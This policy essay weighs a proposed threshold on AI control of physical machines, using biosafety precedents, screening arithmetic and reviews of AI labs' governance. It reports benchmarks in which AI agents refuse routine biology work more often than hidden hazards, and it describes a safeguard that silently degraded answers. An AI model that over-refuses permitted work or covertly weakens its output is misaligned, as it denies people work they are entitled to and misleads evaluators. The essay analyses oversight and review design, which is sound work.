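A physical-control threshold could include a similar forecast. This would give a lab time to prepare safeguards before a model could do the damage, but it would be harder for outsiders to check a lab's finding that a model had met the threshold. The doubling time of 53.9 days, for example, comes from four months of results on one type of robot, and its 95 per cent interval is 36 to 60 days. Someone who expected the trend to continue would have declared the threshold met in October, but others could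 reasonably have waited if they thought the remaining tasks were much harder, as the bottles suggest.

### Ferrets and people

Virologists face a similar problem when they try to estimate whether an altered virus would spread between people. They can't ethically infect volunteers with a potential pandemic virus, so the H5N1 experiments of 2011 used ferrets. Buhnerkempe and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Influenza Transmission in the Ferret Model to Transmission in Humans*, compared 240 estimates of how readily flu viruses spread in the two species. Transmission among ferrets explained 66 per cent of the variation in human transmission between flu subtypes. That makes ferrets a useful guide, but the researchers concluded that small samples and biological uncertainty prevent a definite verdict on a particular virus. For example, if a virus reaches three of four exposed ferrets, the 95 per cent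 interval for its true rate of spread among ferrets is about 19 to 99 per cent, and that doesn't include the uncertainty in applying the result to people.

Ferrets stand in for people in virus tests, much as a simulator stands in for the physical world in robot tests, and both kinds of test often rely on very few trials. US officials have based their policies on what experts could reasonably anticipate, so serious doubt leads to a review even without proof that a virus would spread between people. An AI lab could treat an inconclusive robot test the same way.

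Unlike virologists, AI evaluators can put the actual machine behind a fence, replace the dangerous chemicals with water, and let the model run the machine 300 times.

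## Would a threshold hold back legitimate robotics research?

A physical-control threshold would probably slow some legitimate robotics research, mainly by making people wait for decisions or drop work they aren't sure is allowed. Nobody has measured the effect, because no lab has such a threshold. The nearest evidence comes from laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens and, more recently, from biologists whose questions AI companies' safeguards have blocked.

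### The price of an anthrax paper

Two US laws, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, restricted who could work with select agents and added many procedures. To check whether the laws had damaged research, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University later compared the scientific literature on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the laws. As a control, the team used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent.

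Research on both select agents, anthrax and Ebola, grew after 2002, with more papers a year and a steady supply of new authors, but each paper cost more. According to Discover's *Study*, $1 million of US funding produced 17 anthrax papers before the laws and 3 afterwards. The figure for Ebola fell from 14 to 6, while the figure for the control stayed the same. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) summarized the finding by saying that the laws made the research more expensive but did not stifle it.

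The effects on collaboration were mixed. More organisations published together on both agents, and US scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but such partnerships shrank in anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. The laws mainly targeted people who held dangerous strains, so this decline may be a chilling effect on research the laws barely regulated. Authors also left select agent research faster than before, which did not happen in the control field.

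The study can't show how much of the extra cost came from the laws. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, points out that the Bush administration also increased funding for this research. New money often pays for buildings and staff years before any papers appear. If funding had grown fivefold while the number of papers only doubled, papers per dollar would have fallen by 60 per cent without any new rules. Comparison with the control, *Klebsiella* research, can't separate the two effects, because that research was outside both the new rules and the biodefence funding boom. The researchers Casman spoke to all complained about paperwork, which is some direct evidence against the rules. The laws probably raised costs, but it is doubtful that they did so fivefold on their own.

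### Eleven abandoned projects and forty suspended ones

The funding pause of October 2014 affected a much smaller field than robotics. NIH initially identified 18 projects, while one of its institutes, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year alone. In *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, the Congressional Research Service expected the pause to affect a narrow field and listed delayed results, researchers leaving the subject, and work moving to other countries as possible harms.

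Even so, the boundary confused people. NSABB (2014) recorded that officials had to send letters of clarification to all the researchers they had first told that the pause affected them. Researchers whose work did fall within the pause could get an exemption if the head of the funding agency found the work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The Congressional Research Service counted 18 projects and 7 exemptions, which also leaves 11 projects without an exemption.

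HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) said the government intended to finish its deliberations in 12 months. They took 38, judging by the dates in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. By then, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, Collins considered the 11 remaining studies "probably obsolete", so the temporary pause had much the same effect on those researchers as a ban.

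The suspensions that followed the executive order of May 2025 have lasted more than a year. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It also cited a letter in which an NIH official flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that NIH was keeping 40 projects suspended and had since stopped at least several more. Some of the suspended projects used no pathogens and studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses. In a letter protesting the suspensions, ASM, the microbiologists' society, said this kind of research already went through a high level of review.

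### Accidents that never happened

Supporters of strict rules can reply that the rules are meant to deter some research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in 2017 that the review replacing the pause should disallow experiments that make viruses more dangerous. On his view, abandoning the 11 projects would count as a success.

It is hard to check whether such a rule works, because an accident it prevents leaves no record. Suppose a group of experiments has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. Stopping the experiments would save an average of 100 lives a year. But they would have about a 99.97% chance of running for three years without starting a pandemic, so the record for those years would probably look the same whether or not they were stopped. Records of the laboratory accidents that do happen are also incomplete. The Congressional Research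 Service notes that no single repository collects reports of them and that institutions don't share some of the data.

Some of the harm to research also goes unrecorded, since people keep track of suspended grants but not of students who choose a different subject because of the rules.

Robotics has better records of ordinary accidents, so if a rule prevented many warehouse injuries, the drop would appear in the statistics within a few years. But a physical-control threshold would target rare disasters, so its benefits would be about as hard to observe as those of the pathogen rules.

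### Most flagged projects would be harmless

Suppose a screen for dangerous robotics projects is right 95 per cent of the time, for dangerous and harmless projects alike. If 50 of 10,000 projects are dangerous, the screen flags about 48 of them, along with about 497 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only about one in 11 flagged projects is therefore dangerous. Harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, so even a 5 per cent error rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

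With numbers like these, a flag is a good reason to look more closely at a project, but not to stop it. The table adds a second review that is also right 95 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first screen.

| Stage | Projects | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 |
| Flagged by the first screen | about 545 | about 48 | about 497 |
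| Restricted after the second review | about 70 | about 45 | about 25 |

The second review clears about 472 harmless projects but also lets two or three additional dangerous ones through. The first screen also greatly reduces the reviewers' work. If a careful review takes 20 hours, reviewing 545 projects would occupy about six people for a year, while reviewing all 10,000 would occupy about 110.

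Real reviews would do worse than this, because two groups of experts often miss the same things. Projects that could cause a disaster may also be much rarer than 50 in 10,000. If there were only five, the same screen would flag about 505 projects, about 500 of them harmless. In comments on an earlier policy, ASM warned that broad and vague definitions waste money and people on reviewing projects that pose no threat.

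In 2025, NIH skipped the second stage. According to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's leadership asked NIAID to identify projects that might meet the executive order's definition. NIAID's staff listed projects, then assessed them and shortened the list. NIH called that assessment inappropriate and ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Its leaders may have read the order correctly, but they treated a first-stage flag as a reason to stop work. An AI lab could avoid this by letting projects continue during the second review, perhaps with a person approving each of the machine's actions.

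### Biologists and AI safeguards

A screen that is right 95 per cent of the time would be better than the safeguards biologists now face. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, which the agent could identify as a toxin by examining the attached file.

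Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from filters that companies apply before the model starts to reason, and these filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen". GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4 per cent.

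A screen with this pattern would be worse at finding dangerous projects than picking projects at random. If it flagged 40 per cent of the harmless projects in the earlier example and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, 10 of the 3,990 flagged projects would be dangerous. That is 0.25 per cent, half the share expected in a random selection. Everyday error rates are probably lower, however, because Wintermute and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing routine tasks that often sounded risky and hiding the dangers in the others.

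Models also differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a select agent. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across the models. A biologist refused by one model can therefore usually find another that will help, but so can an attacker. A strict robotics threshold at one lab might likewise send both honest and dishonest users to a rival.

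Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling the riskiest prompts from the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than its predecessors and caught no more of the risky prompts.

Anthropic knowingly accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model at launch. Refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. In August, Anthropic reduced the diversions by about 85 per cent in its own tests.

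The improvement mostly helped students, doctors and people with health questions. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards.

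These safeguards already limit AI control of some machines. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard lets Claude operate laboratory equipment, but Anthropic said in August that it would still limit biologists and chemists to its Opus models for now. A biology laboratory therefore needed special permission to have the strongest available Claude model design and run its experiments.

### Trusted access

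Such permission usually comes through a trusted-access scheme, in which a company checks who a user is and then relaxes some safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes a category of test questions that models should answer only for verified researchers.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser restrictions on their field. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that when the company announced the two models, it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and Mythos was available only to a set of US organisations. A Nigerian laboratory working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, which is common in West Africa, would not have qualified. Anthropic said it was working to include international partners.

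OpenAI also has a trusted-access scheme for biology. In a post on the company's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biomedical researcher complained of being told to apply after the model blocked ordinary academic work. The researcher had reported much the same problem a year earlier. This is only one user's account, but anyone who has to apply for access before asking an ordinary question may not bother.

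Companies do have reason to check users' identities. According to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, Anthropic cut off a group of researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, though it didn't know whether they intended to make a weapon. But an identity check can't stop an attacker who is a genuine expert. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at a US Army laboratory, who would probably have passed any such check.

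A robotics scheme could verify the equipment as well as the person. For example, a developer could unlock physical control only for a registered robot at a known address, where an inspector could confirm that it was behind a fence. Biological advice is much harder to restrict this way because a user can copy it and take it anywhere.

### Who would bear the cost in robotics?

Under the combined draft threshold, the developer has to restrict risky uses of equipment and write safety cases, but other people would bear much of the burden.

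A threshold would affect **university groups** mostly through models they didn't train. Their own robot models are probably too weak to reach the alert level. But a group that controls its robots with a general-purpose model such as Astra could suddenly lose that ability if OpenAI restricted the model. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step ends the whole run. On a real robot, a refusal might also leave an arm raised with something heavy in its gripper. Few robotics departments have an equivalent of a biosafety committee to help with any paperwork.

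Open-weight developers would face the hardest requirement, because their safety case has to cover other people's foreseeable uses, and a general robot model could end up on almost any machine. Some developers might decide that no argument would be good enough and keep their weights private. Students and researchers who rely on free models would then lose access to them and be less able to check published results.

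**Assistive and surgical robotics** could face delays that matter to patients. Regulators already review these machines as medical devices, so a second review might add little safety. If it delayed an assistive arm by six months and 10,000 people were waiting for one, they would lose 5,000 person-years of help. Requiring a person to approve each action would also seriously burden a user who can barely move or speak.

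**Small firms** would pay the same fixed costs from smaller budgets. A $500,000 safety case would take a tenth of a $5 million start-up's budget but a negligible share of Google's. The anthrax study is mildly reassuring, because Casman's team had expected research to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions after the laws, and it didn't. But those institutions were working during a funding boom, which a robotics start-up can't count on. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis suggest that governments provide central capability tests, because making developers responsible for reducing risk can burden innovation. A public test site for robot models could spare small firms much of the expense.

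Safety researchers need models and robots to attempt dangerous things. Leet and colleagues found that models would put a lithium battery in a pot of water, but only because the researchers were free to give that instruction. A safeguard that blocked such instructions would make the product safer but hinder this research unless researchers could switch it off.

Hidden safeguards would be worse, because they could mislead researchers about what a model can do. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a restriction that weakened some answers without users' knowledge, unlike its visible restrictions on biology and hacking. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. If a developer restricted robot control in the same way, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. Developers should at least tell users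 when a safeguard has changed what the model does.

### Exemptions

An exemption based on kinetic energy would be simple to apply, because how hard a machine can hit something can be calculated from its mass and speed. A 20-kilogram crate moving at 2 metres a second has 40 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 20 × 2²), while a 1,500-kilogram car at 15 metres a second has about 170,000. A 100-joule limit, for example, would exempt most laboratory arms, small household robots and assistive devices. US rules similarly exempt hobbyists from registering drones that weigh less than 250 grams.

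The energy exemption would also cover the automated biology laboratory, the most worrying of the six test cases, because a pipetting robot moves very little weight. It would cover a household robot that started a fire, too, since the energy would come from the stove and not the robot. The exemption would therefore need to exclude machines that handle pathogens, toxic chemicals or fuel.

A scale exemption could cover anyone who runs fewer than 100 machines. This would help universities and small firms, and fit the concern about one model failing in many places. But it would also exempt a single dangerous site, and a company could divide a large fleet among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. The rule would work better if, like the combined draft, it counted all the machines that run the same model, whoever owns them.

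A research exemption could cover any fenced machine that uses harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. It would protect most experiments, including deliberate tests of dangerous behaviour. But it would also let people train a model on the fenced machine and then use that model elsewhere, so the exemption should end when the model leaves the fenced area.

### Deadlines, rulings, appeals and sunset clauses

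Deadlines would address the delays that made 11 pathogen projects obsolete, but their effect depends on what happens to projects that miss them. If late projects are approved automatically, overworked reviewers will let dangerous ones through. In the base-rate example, if reviewers assessed only 400 of the 545 flagged projects in time, the other 145 would go ahead, including about 13 dangerous ones. The true number would probably be higher, because the most dangerous projects often take the longest to assess. If late projects are refused instead, reviewers can block work by doing nothing. A better default might be to let late projects go ahead within fixed limits on force, space and materials until the reviewers decide.

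Urgent cases may need faster review. A US Senate bill on risky pathogen research included expedited review during emergencies, and Pandora Report's *A Risky Review of Research* (2024) counted this among the bill's few good points. For robots, an emergency might be a damaged nuclear plant that people can't safely enter. A company might call a commercial deadline an emergency, so someone outside the company should have to declare the emergency.

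A developer seeking an advance ruling describes its plan and gets a binding answer before spending money on it. Such rulings would most help researchers who avoid an area only because the threshold's wording is vague. But they would also let through projects that change after the ruling or that applicants describe too favourably. Each ruling would therefore have to name the model, the equipment and the task, and it would lapse when the developer replaced the model. At the current pace of model releases, developers could have to reapply every few months.

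Appeals would correct some mistakes but create others. Suppose the developers of all 70 projects restricted in the example appealed to a panel that was also right 95 per cent of the time. The panel would lift the restrictions on about 24 of the 25 harmless projects and about 2 of the 45 dangerous ones. That seems worthwhile if a dangerous project could injure a few people, but perhaps not if it could cause a pandemic. Large companies can also afford to appeal more often than universities, so the people who most need an appeal might not bring one.

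Under a sunset clause, the threshold would expire on a set date unless the lab renewed it. The lab would have to review the evidence again, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. But that research turned out to be safer than people had feared, while robot models are becoming more capable every few months. If a lab let the threshold lapse through neglect, it would remove the safeguards from models more dangerous than those the threshold was written for. It would be safer to put the expiry date on individual restrictions, such as a ban on a particular model running a particular machine. The threshold would stay in force, but the lab would have to justify each restriction again, perhaps every six months.

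## Who should review the research and decide whether the threshold is crossed?

Deadlines and appeals help only if the reviewers understand the work and are free to refuse it. In biology, several bodies share the decision, from the researcher's own university up to the federal government. AI labs leave it mainly to their own executives, and outside evaluators can only advise them. A physical-control threshold probably needs an outside panel that can stop a developer from connecting a particular model to a particular machine but has no power over the model's other uses.

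### Biology's layers of review

Researchers first screen their own work by comparing their plans with the official lists and definitions. They know the experiment best, but they also want it to go ahead.

An institutional biosafety committee then checks the containment. Under the NIH Guidelines, the committee needs at least five members. At least two must have no tie to the institution apart from serving on the committee, and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members can't take part in reviewing their own projects, except to answer questions. The committee can refuse a project or demand stronger containment.

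The institutional review entity considers whether others could misuse the results. Under the 2014 policy on dual-use research, the university had 30 days to tell the funding agency that a project qualified and 90 days to send a draft plan for reducing the risk. It also had to give researchers a way to appeal.

From 2017, officials at the health department judged proposals for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens against eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question. The officials made recommendations, and the funding agency decided whether to fund the projects. By most public counts, three projects had reached this review by early 2023.

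The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity mostly advises on policy and can't approve or stop a project. The federal board created by the July 2026 policy has more power because it can block funding for a flagged project.

### Secrecy, conflicts of interest and uneven committees

The number of projects, three in about five years, may be low because very little research was dangerous enough to need departmental review, or because funding agencies referred too little of it. GAO recommended in 2023 that the health department set a clearer standard for what researchers could "reasonably anticipate", so the low number is poor evidence that agencies referred the projects they should have.

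The reviews were also secret. In 2019, *Science* reported that the department had approved further work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams, which had made the ferret-transmissible flu viruses, and had not announced the approval. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, objected that the public could see neither the reasoning nor the names of the reviewers. The department replied that the reviews contained confidential details of grant proposals. That is a good reason to withhold the proposals, especially since a full account of a dangerous experiment could help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a summary of why the officials approved the work.

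Critics also see a conflict of interest when NIH oversees research it funds and when universities judge projects that bring them money. Barring review committee members from judging their own projects doesn't remove their employer's financial interest. Some critics therefore want a separate agency, like the one that licenses nuclear plants. Defenders of the current system answer that the people who understand an experiment mostly work in the same field, and that an agency with no ties to that field might miss dangers a colleague would notice.

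Local committees vary a lot. In 2004, the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked committees across the US for their minutes. Many couldn't produce useful ones, and some seemed to have rarely met. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes online, which makes inactive committees much easier to spot. Local review has one advantage over a federal board, which is that its members work close enough to visit the laboratory easily.

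### Who decides at the AI labs

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

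The board and the trust must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Extra approval makes sense here because a company can nearly always point to a rival. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

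Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it decides the model hasn't, it doesn't have to get an outside review. The trust can request a review in other cases. If Anthropic added a physical-control threshold without changing this rule, a model could cross that threshold without Anthropic having to get an outside review.

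Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers can't have family, romantic or household ties to its staff. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. It chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The chief executive appoints the group and makes the final decision or delegates it, and the board can reverse that decision.

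It is less clear who does this assessment at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The company said its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, different people are responsible for different subjects. Physical control is not one of those subjects, so OpenAI would have to put someone in charge of it.

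Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function". Its framework doesn't specify who belongs to this body, who appoints them or whether anyone can appeal. The same body can allow a small release, such as to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments.

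### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, and the terms of review changed considerably during 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In September, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then edit METR's draft, but METR approved the final text.

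Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed its misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, but if it had vetoed the review, readers couldn't have known. The Risk Report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude has an obvious conflict of interest in judging whether it is trustworthy.

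METR had much better access for its review of the section on automated research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says it neither requested nor received access to try those models.

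The disagreement was about Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

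In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Reviewers can therefore agree with a lab about the level of risk but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. A panel reviewing AI control of physical systems should have to answer both questions.

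Redactions can keep the public from checking an outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

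*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and concluded that the threshold already looked crossed. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold. The day before its declaration, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both findings can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. An earlier version of the share filing had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's review may not have changed the outcome.

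The declaration did not trigger an automatic pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for security threats, and to have at least one disinterested outsider review its Risk Reports. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

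In September, Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence that it is independent. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic decided what METR saw, what it could publish and what happened next.

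### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

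The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict who sends what to an outside organisation, but it could also use those restrictions to get rid of critics. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

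A written agreement could prevent some of these disputes by listing what staff may share with reviewers without asking a manager. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its safety policy and lets them report anonymously. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't seem to cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

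### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

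Companies must therefore have auditors a month before the standards are due. A company could hire a firm in December to check its paperwork and learn in January that the job requires people who can test a model. Companies will also choose their own auditors, as they do in finance, where the law sets the rules on independence.

Anthropic had already started working with METR, the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI, Google and Meta also have some experience with outside evaluators. They and Anthropic took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. None of these evaluators is known for inspecting machinery.

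### Choices in designing a review board

The table compares some existing reviewers on the choices that a board for physical control would also have to make.

| Reviewer | What triggers a review | Who appoints the reviewers | Can they stop work? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University biosafety committee | A researcher registers covered work | The university | Yes | Before most covered work starts |
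| Federal board under the July 2026 policy | A researcher or funding agency flags a project | The federal government | Yes, for federally funded work | Normally 90 days |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report is ready | The company | Yes | A report every three to six months |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | A model past one threshold and heavy redactions, or a request from the trust | The company, with the trust's approval | No | 30 days |
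| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | A model may reach a tracked threshold | The chief executive | No, it advises the chief executive | Before release |
| Google DeepMind's governance function | A model reaches a listed level | Not public | Yes | Before release |

The trigger for a board's review should be a fact that an outsider can check. A board that convenes only when a developer concludes its own model is dangerous will rarely meet. An outsider could mostly check the combined draft's counts of machines and essential sites, since customers' contracts would normally show both.

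A developer shouldn't choose the panel that reviews its research. An industry body or a regulator could keep a roster of qualified people and assign them to cases, leaving out anyone who owns shares in the developer or recently worked there. This would be slower than hiring a familiar firm, and there may not be enough experts at first. The developer could still pay the body that keeps the roster a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the panel's decision.

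Labs will resist giving an outside panel the power to stop work, and their objections are reasonable. A panel that gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products has an incentive to block too much work. The lab also knows its model best and has to pay if somebody sues. But university biosafety committees have had this power since 1976, and genetic engineering still grew into a large industry. Limiting the panel's power to one kind of equipment would also limit the harm from its mistakes.

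The panel could publish its decision, its main reasons and any dissent, as courts do. It would need to see the unredacted evidence, and could then say whether it agreed with what the developer had withheld from the public. Anthropic already asks its outside reviewers to assess its redactions.

Appeals should go to people who did not make the original decision. Neighbours and workers should be able to appeal an approval, just as the applicant can appeal a refusal. Otherwise the panel will hear mainly from companies seeking approval.

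### Who should review a machine?

A panel of AI evaluators could judge whether a model understands chemistry but might not notice that a laboratory's emergency valve had rusted open. Reviewing AI-controlled equipment requires at least three other kinds of knowledge.

Functional-safety engineers design and check the systems that are meant to act when something goes wrong, such as the circuit that cuts the power to an overheating reactor. They can estimate how often such a circuit will fail when needed. They usually can't estimate how often a language model's actions will make it necessary, so they have to work with people who test models. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, also has a useful rule about assessors' independence. A colleague who didn't work on the system can assess it if the stakes are low, but at the highest level the assessors must come from a separate organisation.

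Site operators know how people actually use the equipment. They may know that the night shift silences a particular alarm because it goes off every hour, or that technicians bypass an interlock during cleaning. An off-site developer won't find this in the manual. US process-safety rules already require a plant's hazard-analysis team to include an employee with experience of the process.

The people exposed to the machines, including technicians, cleaners, patients and neighbours, should be represented in the review. Biosafety committees have community members for a similar reason, but the university chooses them and may prefer people who won't cause trouble. Letting workers elect their own representative would be better. That person may not be able to judge a benchmark, but can ask who will be in the building at night and whether anyone has told those people how to get out.

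### A chemistry laboratory goes before the board

A hypothetical company wants a general-purpose model to run its chemistry laboratory overnight. The model would choose the reactions, operate the equipment and plan the next batch, with nobody watching and no fixed limits on what it could try. This arrangement is Level 4 in the combined draft. The company and the model's developer file a joint application that names the model, the equipment, the chemicals and everyone who works in the building. The model can do a day's unfamiliar laboratory work by itself, so it has reached the alert level and the board must review the plan.

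The organisation that keeps the roster assigns seven people to the panel within ten days: two AI evaluators, a functional-safety engineer, a process chemist, the manager of another automated laboratory, a technician elected by the staff, and a tenant from the offices upstairs. One evaluator owns shares in the developer, so the organisation replaces her.

On the site visit, the engineer finds that the laboratory shares its ventilation with an office floor where 120 people work, some of them late into the evening. The company keeps a 10-kilogram cylinder of carbon monoxide for its reactions. If all the gas leaked into the 5,000 cubic metres of air on that floor, the concentration would be 2 grams per cubic metre, or about 1,750 parts per million. US health officials consider 1,200 parts per million immediately dangerous to life.

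In the trial, the evaluators replace the chemicals with water and let the model complete 300 runs. In four of them, it sends a command that would have been unsafe with the real chemicals, and a separate safety controller blocks each one. The company plans 5,000 runs a year, which would produce about 67 unsafe commands (5,000 × 4/300). The engineer estimates that the controller fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, so one unsafe command would get through about every 15 years. If one in ten of the commands that got through released the gas into the offices, the accident would happen about once in 150 years.

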